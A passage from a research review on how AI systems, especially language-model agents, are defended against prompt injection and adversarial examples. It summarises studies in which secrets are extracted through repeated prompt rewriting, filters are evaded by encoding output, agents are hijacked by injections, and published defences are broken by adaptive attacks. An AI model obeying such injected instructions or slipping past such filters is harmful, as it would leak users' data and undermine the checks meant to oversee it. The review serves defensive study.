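An email assistant that reads mail from anyone, has access to private data and can send mail to anyone without review could obey a spam message and forward the user's inbox to the attacker. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it never sees the spam, but it also misses first messages from new customers. If it has no access to private data, the attack achieves nothing, but the assistant is of little use outside a test environment. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, it keeps most of its functions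 but takes more of the user's time.

An agent can also give up different properties at different times. Meta suggests that an agent could search the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. A CaMeL assistant can read untrusted notes, open private files and send email in the same session, and CaMeL's policies are meant to provide such a check.

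The Rule of Two requires no special software, and a developer can apply it before writing any code. But Meta acknowledges that the rule suits background agents poorly, because nobody is there to approve their actions, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule is also meant to prevent only the most serious consequences, so a fooled agent that follows it can still give the user false information.

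### A filter that has the secret

Some checks outside the model need no new architecture. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets, including an access token, and tested nine configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, was both the chatbot and the attacker. The attacker sent ten prompts per round, kept the five that had revealed the most and rewrote them, for up to 500 rounds.

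Instructions to the model, markers around the user's text and screening of the input all failed after 39 to 277 rounds. Only the two configurations with an output filter prevented leaks. The filter used a few fixed rules in the application's code to block any reply containing text from the developer's prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each configuration.

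The perfect score does not show that no secret escaped. The program that counted leaks searched replies for the secrets, the chatbot's name and long phrases from the prompt, much as the filter did. A reply that spelled the token out letter by letter, or put it into a simple code, could have passed the filter and then counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss such replies. The test does show that no attacker got an exact copy of the secret past the filter. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing.

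The filter also works only because the developer knows the secrets in advance. An access token is a fixed string that should never appear in a reply, so a program can search for it. The developer of an email assistant can't list the secrets this way. A user may want to send a doctor the same sentence about a medical appointment that an attacker wants to steal. Whether to block the sentence depends on where it came from and where it is going, which CaMeL's tags record.

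Deep and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of the prompt altogether, which is better than using a filter. A separate service can hold the token and carry out the operation when the model sends a request. Nobody can then extract the token from the model, though an attacker may still be able to misuse the operation.

### Combining layers

Security engineers usually recommend several layers of defence, on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks, such as instructions disguised in a particular way. Even at 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

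Combining defences helped in the tests by Deep and colleagues. Apart from the output filter, each defence used alone eventually allowed a leak scoring 0.9 or more, on a scale where a single secret scored 0.30. When the researchers used all of these defences together, still without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst of those leaks scored 0.10, so no reply contained an exact secret.

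*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) found a similar effect with detectors. A detector that looks for changes in writing style went from catching every attack to catching none when the attacker kept the text short. A combination of detectors caught all 20 of the same attacks, or 14 without its language-model classifier. But the attacker had adapted to the style detector, not to the whole combination. With only 20 attacks, the combination's true detection rate could be as low as about 86%. Munirathinam also wrote the software, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

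Layers of defence that look different can share a weakness. Foerster and colleagues considered comparing a web page's appearance on screen with its underlying code, which might expose a fake button. But someone who buys an advertisement controls both its appearance and its code, and can make them agree. A language model that checks another language model's work may likewise be fooled by the same text. A detector and a permission check in ordinary code are a better pair, because an instruction that fools the detector does not change the permissions.

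Defences can also undo one another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2025) gives the example of a watermark, which lets a developer prove that someone has stolen a model. The developer trains the model to respond in an unusual way to certain inputs, and later checks whether a suspected copy does the same. Adversarial training can suppress these responses, so a more robust model may lose its watermark. However, adversarial training and protection against poisoned data can support each other.

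Duddu and colleagues predict whether two defences are compatible by checking whether the later one removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or overwrites its changes. A common rule of thumb is that defences are compatible if they act at different stages, such as before and after training. On eight combinations with known results, their method was 90% accurate and the rule of thumb 40%, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. On 30 combinations that they tested themselves, the figures were 86% and 36%. These experiments involved classifiers, and defences for agents may conflict in other ways. For example, a monitor cannot check text that another defence hides from it.

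### Use in deployed products

By late 2026, large developers were recommending limits on what agents can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from August, advises security teams to verify who an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The guide is advice to customers and provides little evidence of how many deployed agents follow it. Meta illustrates the Rule of Two with hypothetical products, and all the CaMeL results above come from benchmarks. Deep and colleagues say their company has found deployed agents that, given a single prompt, will list every tool they can call and demonstrate them.

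## Whether a defence protects against attacks it was not built for

A limit on what an agent may do works the same way against old and new attacks. Training and filters are less dependable against new ones, because developers can prepare a model only for attacks they know about or can imagine. The case for a general defence therefore depends on how well its robustness transfers to attacks the developers did not prepare for.

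In an early example, Mądry and colleagues' digit network resisted small changes to every pixel but failed when an attacker changed a dozen pixels completely. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no model can resist both kinds of change on one simple task, so such failures are not always the fault of a particular network.

### A task on which no model can resist both attacks

In this invented task, a classifier predicts whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η when the label is +1, or −η when it is −1.

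Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time, but when the classifier adds them all up, the random parts mostly cancel out. The total averages 300 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 100, so it has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time. The classifier could rely on either the strong feature or the total of the weak ones.

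An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can lower every weak feature by 0.06, which turns an average of 0.03 into −0.03. The weak features then look just as they would for the other label. The strong feature drops only from 1 to 0.94, so it keeps the right sign.

An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can do the opposite by using all of it to move the strong feature from 1 to −1. The same budget spread over the weak features would reduce their total of about 300 by only 2.

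Combining the two kinds of evidence does not help. An example with the label +1 that the ℓ∞ attack has changed follows exactly the same probability distribution as an example with the label −1 that the ℓ1 attack has changed. In both, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones lean towards −1. The classifier cannot tell the two examples apart, but their correct labels are opposite, so its accuracies under the two attacks must add up to 100%.

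The theorem says that for every classifier:

(*R*∞ + *R*1) / 2 ≥ 1/2

*R*∞ is the error rate under the worst ℓ∞ change of up to 2η, and *R*1 is the error rate under the worst ℓ1 change of up to 2. A classifier that outputs +1 for every input achieves the bound.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, like the pixels of an image, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. When the attacker can move the strong feature to any of *N* positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√*N*. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

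They also warn that such data are much simpler than real data, and that the theorem does not necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The proof requires that one attacker can reverse all of the strong evidence and the other can reverse all of the weak evidence. With an ℓ1 budget below 1, the strong feature would keep its sign and a classifier could rely on it under both attacks. A photograph of a panda contains outlines, colours and textures, and perhaps neither attacker could reverse all of them. People can usually read a digit after either kind of change, so some evidence must survive both. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network can learn to use that evidence.

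### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST digits against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, ℓ1 changes of up to 10 and ℓ2 changes of up to 2. They also trained one against all three, by computing each kind of attack on every digit and using whichever raised the loss most. These are the networks' accuracies on 1,000 test digits. In the last column, a digit counts as lost if any of the attacks fooled the network on it:

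| Trained against | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | ℓ2 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Robustness carried over quite well between ℓ1 and ℓ2, but hardly at all between either and ℓ∞. Joint training helped a great deal, but fell short of the 71.8% in the last column that a single network could have reached with no trade-off.

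The shortfall is partly due to the training method. Because ℓ∞ training on MNIST hides gradients, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks failed during joint training, and the network learned little from them. The 52.4% therefore does not measure how much robustness the task itself makes impossible.

On CIFAR-10 photographs the loss of accuracy was smaller. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under them, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks kept 66.2% under those. A network trained against both kept 61.1% when the attacker could choose between the two, about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off. This network reached 100% accuracy on its training images, a sign of overfitting, so more data might recover some of the loss, as synthetic images later did for training against ℓ∞ attacks alone.

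Transfer was also lopsided on the photographs. The network trained against ℓ1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the one trained against ℓ∞ changes kept only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. A developer who can train against only one kind of attack should therefore choose it for how well it protects against the others, and ℓ∞, the most common choice in research, transferred poorly here.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of changes. Tramèr and Boneh took networks trained against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations, then attacked them with a weaker version of each at the same time. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Training against several attacks therefore doesn't fully protect against combinations of them, at least when the attacks are as different as noise and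 rotation.

The computation needed for joint training grows in proportion to the number of attack types, so it is a poor way to defend against every attack. A company whose attackers have only two or three practical options might still accept the extra computation.

### Snow, fog and warped photographs

Norm-bounded changes are only a small part of what an attacker can do to a photograph. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on a hundred ImageNet classes. Three types were bounded by the three norms. The other two were elastic attacks, which warp the picture slightly, and JPEG attacks, which alter the numbers in a compressed image file. They trained networks against each type at a range of perturbation sizes, then ran every attack on every network.

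Elastic training transferred worst. Training against the larger warps made a network more resistant to them but less resistant to every other type of attack. ℓ2 training was more useful than ℓ∞ training because it led to slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy under all the others. The study covered many attack sizes, since a network may seem to resist a new attack only because the researcher chose a weak version of it.

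The same researchers then built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for "unforeseen" attacks, meaning those that the defence's designer did not train against (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*). It includes attacks that draw snow, fog or a striped texture called Gabor noise over a picture. The program adjusts the flakes or the fog to raise the network's error, so they differ from random bad weather.

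For each attack, a network's score is:

100 × (its total accuracy over six attack sizes) / (the total for networks trained against that attack)

A score of 100 means that the network does as well against an unforeseen attack as specialists trained for it. The overall score averages six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. The ℓ∞ score in the table uses the same formula for ℓ∞ attacks:

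| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Best ℓ2 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Best joint ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

The best ℓ2 training more than tripled the unforeseen score. It helped against every attack except fog, even though snow and warping have little in common with small changes to pixel values. Robustness is therefore general to some extent. But the best networks still got only about half the specialists' score, and joint training added 0.2 points while doubling the computation.

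In the ℓ∞ rows, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by almost 5. Past a certain budget, these networks seem to have learned the peculiarities of ℓ∞ attacks. Choosing a model from an ℓ∞ leaderboard is therefore risky if it may face other attacks.

Some methods without adversarial training also helped. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered pictures, raised the unforeseen score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2. This is still far below the score for ℓ2 training, but AugMix also raised clean accuracy slightly.

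A later edition of this paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), kept the title and original date but used all of ImageNet and many more attacks. The team designed eighteen attacks and adapted a nineteenth from earlier work. They score a model by its average accuracy under eight of the nineteen, including snow, wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and blocks of enlarged pixels. They also ran a study with people to check that the altered pictures kept their meaning.

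| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, up to 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, up to 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, up to 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 27.7% |

The other models are newer and larger than ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 but did better on unforeseen attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks, but not to norm-bounded attacks.

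DINOv2's average lead over the adversarially trained ViT-base is small, but the two models differ widely on individual attacks. Under the polygon attack, DINOv2 kept 46.2% accuracy and ViT-base 8.1%. Under the JPEG attack, DINOv2 kept 14.3% and ViT-base 52.6%. The choice between them is easy for someone who knows which of these attacks to expect, but on average both fail on almost three-quarters of attacked pictures. These are white-box results, so a weaker attacker would do less damage.

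### When robustness should carry over

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) looked for conditions under which training against one set of changes, *S*, protects against an attacker's larger set, *T*. They treated an attack as unforeseen only if *T* contained everything in *S* and more.

They split a network into two parts. The feature extractor, *h*, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier on top turns those numbers into scores. The "variation" of *h* is the furthest apart that an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

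*V*(*h*, *T*) = average of [ max over *x*₁, *x*₂ in *T*(*x*) of ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖₂ ]

Their bound then limits how much worse the unforeseen attack can be:

loss under *T* − loss under *S* ≤ ρ × σ × *V*(*h*, *T*)

Here σ limits how quickly the scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores. If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and the variation is 0.1, the average loss under the unforeseen attack is at most 0.2 higher than under the training attack. Lipschitz certificates are based on similar reasoning.

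A developer cannot measure variation under changes nobody has thought of. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that variation under *T* is limited by some function of variation under *S*, so that reducing variation under *S* also reduces it under *T*. The argument could fail at this assumption, as Tramèr and Boneh's task shows. With η = 0.03, two ℓ∞ changes can give the strong feature values at most 0.12 apart, but two ℓ1 changes can give it values 4 apart. A developer who measured only the ℓ∞ variation would have little idea of the danger from ℓ1 changes.

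A small gap makes the bound useful only if the loss under the training attack is also low. A network that gives every picture the same features has no variation and therefore no gap, but it cannot tell the pictures apart.

Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises variation under the known attack. They report that this improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on three sets of photographs, including CIFAR-10. They got their strongest results by combining the term with an earlier method that trains on changes limited by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The combination improved accuracy by 21% over the earlier method alone on attacks defined by that estimate. Training on a wide set of changes is a reasonable way to seek generality because it leaves less for an attacker to discover, but it also means that fewer attacks are unforeseen.

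The theorem and the bound are compatible. Robustness carries over when the features that resist the training attack also resist the new one, and Tramèr and Boneh constructed a task in which those features cannot resist both. Photographs seem to fall between these two cases.

### More successful attacks, a weaker agent

Developers of language-model agents face the same problem with prompt injection. They often use reinforcement learning to train an attack program, rewarding it each time an injection makes the agent carry out the attacker's task. They then train the agent to resist the successful injections. An attack program that finds more of these injections might produce a safer agent.

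*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither copy had met in training. The worst-case hijack rate is the share of tasks on which a copy did what the attacker wanted under whichever attack worked best. It was 47.5% for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% for the other.

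They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of training. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Imitation trains it to repeat the actions it took when no injection was present. Their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red, is in the last row:

| Source of training attacks | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Llama, reinforcement | Llama, imitation |
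|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The agent trained on PISmith's collection was weaker in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The other differences are one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so the Llama comparisons hardly test whether a larger collection helps. As Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are not typical of ordinary use.

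He and colleagues think the attack programs kept repeating a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. RL-Hammer is rewarded for varied injections, but it can get that reward by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

To check this, they had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection explained the attacks in one of the unseen tests. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 early in training, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two stages. PIPETTE-Red, which gets an extra reward for a successful injection that known strategies do not explain, reached about 0.60.

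Training on PIPETTE-Red's injections gave the lowest hijack rate in all four settings. This fits the explanation, but PIPETTE-Red also collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A language model assigned the strategy scores, and nobody has checked its judgements against people's. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition explains the whole difference.

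Imitation also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama completed, from 40.2% before training to 16.5% after imitation on PISmith's attacks and 29.9% after imitation on PIPETTE-Red's. This may partly explain the low attack success rates under imitation, because an agent that often gives up will also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions.

The full PIPETTE method avoids most of this loss. It trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual words as well as on the final result. After this training, Qwen completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Five kinds of fixed attack that it had not trained on succeeded 0.48% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% without a defence. Attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 difficult tasks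 on the three models tested this way.

This is the best evidence here that robustness can carry over, because the main training tasks came from a different benchmark. Training and testing were not completely separate, since He and colleagues used some of AgentDojo's simplest attacks early in training, but they left those attacks out of the test. The trained agents also learned a rule about whose instructions to follow, which applies however an injection is worded, while image classifiers have no such simple rule to learn.

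### Whether a general filter can exist

A filter that reads incoming text and blocks attacks would be a more convenient general defence, because it could protect any model without retraining. He and colleagues compared several such products on Qwen3-4B, with 420 attacked tasks for each of five kinds of injection. PromptGuard, a classifier trained to recognise injections, shows how uneven the protection can be:

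| Defence | Lowest hijack rate for any attack | Highest hijack rate for any attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| PromptGuard | 0.0% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard, another classifier | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| CaMeL | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| PIPETTE | 0.0% | 1.4% |

PromptGuard always stopped two of the attacks, so testing it on those alone could make it look more protective than it is. PIGuard did much better on these attacks, but its average hijack rate was higher on a second benchmark. CaMeL's results fell within a narrow range, as one would expect of a design that limits actions and doesn't try to recognise attacks. It also completed 57.7% of ordinary tasks here, about twice the share in the earlier independent tests, so its effect on ordinary tasks must depend heavily on the model and the implementation.

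Better training data could make filters more consistent. There is also a cryptographic argument that a filter cannot catch everything if it has much less computing power than the model it protects. Suppose a user locks a request inside a mathematical puzzle that takes a million steps to solve, and the model can do a million steps but the filter only a thousand. Cryptographers believe some puzzles reveal nothing about their contents to anyone who does less than the full work. The filter then cannot distinguish a puzzle that contains a forbidden request from one that contains a harmless request, so it has to pass both or block both.

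The conclusion holds only if the model solves the puzzle and answers the request inside it, the filter checks only the prompt, and the cryptographic belief is true. Few people send such puzzles, so a developer could also block them all with little disruption, unless attackers can disguise them as ordinary text.

The argument rules out a perfect prompt filter that uses less computing power than the model, but it does not show how many real attackers would get past a good one. It also does not apply to a filter that checks the answer, if the answer is in plain language. An attacker could ask for a coded answer, but a classifier that reads the whole exchange with as much computing power as the model could in principle follow the same steps. This is a reason to prefer classifiers such as Anthropic's probe, which uses the model's own internal calculations, over a small separate program.

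### Evidence that would settle the question

In a convincing test, one group would finish building the defence before a separate group designed new kinds of attack, including combinations. ImageNet-UA comes close, but its attacks are public, so later designers can prepare for them even without training on them. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) offers a framework and a leaderboard that account for how much a defender knew about the attacks in advance, which at least makes differences in that knowledge visible.

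Kang and colleagues' comparison with specialists is the right measure for this dispute. If a single model scored close to 100 against several new families of attack and kept its clean accuracy, there would be little reason to train separately for each deployment. A score that stayed near 50 despite more data and larger models would be evidence for tailoring. The existing scores come from small networks trained on a hundred classes, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with current models.

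The missing experiment for agents is to train copies of one model on equal numbers of injections, drawn from two strategies for one copy and twenty for another, and test them on strategies in neither set. Forty tasks are too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between hijack rates of 27.5% and 47.5%, researchers would need about 90 tasks per agent. For a difference between 15% and 20%, they would need about 900. Developers who report thousands of successful test attacks could already help by saying how many different strategies those attacks used.

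## Whether a defence survives an attacker who knows it

A defence can fail against a familiar kind of attack if the attacker has studied how the defence works. Spammers, for example, could evade a filter once they knew which words it treated as innocent. This problem is especially serious for general defences, because attackers have most reason to study defences that many companies use.

Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, because a design can leak when an employee leaves or a customer takes a product apart, and replacing it may take months. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) apply the principle to classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They would let the attacker at least know the network's architecture and training method and send it queries. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each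 input can stay secret, much like a key.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. Suppose a team collects 1,000 known prompt injections and builds a filter that blocks exactly those texts. The filter stops every attack in the collection, but an attacker can get past it by changing a single word. Real filters learn patterns and don't just memorise texts, but a test on old attacks shows little about how well those patterns catch new ones.

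*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states as an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The paper treats tests with existing attacks, including attacks adapted to earlier defences, as a sanity check.

An adaptive attacker starts once the defence is complete, uses everything known about it, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test data that machine-learning researchers hold back until they have finished training a model.

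### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust.

Suppose a program rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classifying a picture, so that 0.52 becomes 0.5. To decide which way to change a value, PGD calculates how the score would change if the value rose very slightly, perhaps to 0.521. That also rounds to 0.5, so the score stays the same and the calculation gives PGD no direction. But an attacker who is allowed to change the value by up to 0.04 can raise it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the score. The adversarial example still exists, although PGD cannot find it.

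Gradient masking means that a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues found three ways that defences cause it, and a way around each. If a defence includes a step such as rounding, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if that step were absent. If it randomly changes the picture or network, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If it uses a long chain of calculation in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous, the attacker can reformulate the problem to avoid the chain.

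One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. However, adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it, so the developers' own results were a sign that their white-box attack was too weak.

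Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

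Mądry and colleagues' digit network showed the second sign when the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was far more effective than gradient attacks in ℓ2. But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise to a network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might not cover every case.

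### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by tailoring attacks to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this history back to Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without certificates. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models their developers had chosen. The other two used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held.

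According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against an adaptive attack before publication rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they got past all thirteen of the defences they chose from leading conferences. They had selected the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported every result, so they did not simply pick the failures. Twelve of the thirteen development teams replied and confirmed the findings.

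The table gives some results from both studies. All are for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of about 8/255, except the random resizing defence, which its developers built for ImageNet:

| Defence | Robust accuracy reported by its developers | Robust accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture first | 46% | 9% |
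| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Classifier with an adversarially trained detector for each class | 30% | 11% |
| The same detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 45.8% | 47% |

Some attacks only partly broke a defence. Tramèr and colleagues thought the accuracies of 11% and 37% were probably close to the defence's true accuracies under attack, because the defence was simple and longer attacks lowered them by only about one more percentage point.

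Some defences made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Its developers had trained the network on a weaker attack than the one used in this evaluation. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same problem when they trained with a one-step attack.

k-Winners-Take-All masked gradients on purpose. In each layer, it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture could alter which values survived and make the scores jump. Its developers also tried attacks transferred from other networks, but these usually succeed less than half the time and therefore cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of each picture, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell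 to almost zero.

Developers often adapted their attacks to the wrong part of the defence. One detector added noise to a picture and flagged it if the classifier's scores changed in an unusual way. It reportedly caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Its developers had adapted their attack to the noise, but the attack still maximised confidence in the wrong label, and the excess confidence made its examples detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for scores like those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of their examples.

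The 2020 team exposed these failures with well-known tools and attacks simpler than the developers' own. The main difference was probably effort and motive, since someone who has spent months building a defence has little incentive to spend several more trying to break it.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues did a similar exercise in October 2025 and found that developers of language-model defences had largely failed to apply these lessons. Many tested against fixed collections of old jailbreaks and injections, or ran a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence.

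The team tested twelve defences with four kinds of attacker. Three were programs that used gradients, reinforcement learning and repeated search, respectively. In the search attack, one language model rewrote the injection and another judged its progress, for up to 800 queries. The fourth kind was human, with more than 500 people taking part in a contest for $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose attackers to suit each defence, so not every defence faced all four. They applied Kerckhoffs' principle literally with the reinforcement-learning program by giving it the methods section of each defence's paper.

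The success rates below are the shares of tasks on which an automated attack reached its goal:

| How the defence works | Defences | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|
| Adds instructions to the prompt or marks which text to trust | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on collected attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
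| Screens text with a separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| Uses a check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% under static attacks to 96% under the search attack. The rows cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers did not test them all on the same tasks and models.

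A closer comparison on 80 AgentDojo tasks shows how little a static test can reveal. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack:

| Model and defence | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
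| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

GPT-5 Mini got a perfect score on the static test with no defence, but the search attack fooled it on three-quarters of tasks. A developer who added a useless defence to this model could truthfully report that no static attack succeeded.

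Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, reduced the success rate of search attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. It made almost no difference on Gemini, where the search attack still succeeded on 99% of tasks. PIGuard reduced the success rate on both models, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. Nasr and colleagues ran only one search attempt per task, and they expect that several would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

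People did better than the search program. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the program succeeded on 69%, and at least one person succeeded on every combination. This overstates the difference in skill, because it compares a single run of the program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the program, and the program beat the other two. The combined result still matters because a company with a popular product may well face hundreds of attackers, and it needs to know whether any of them will succeed.

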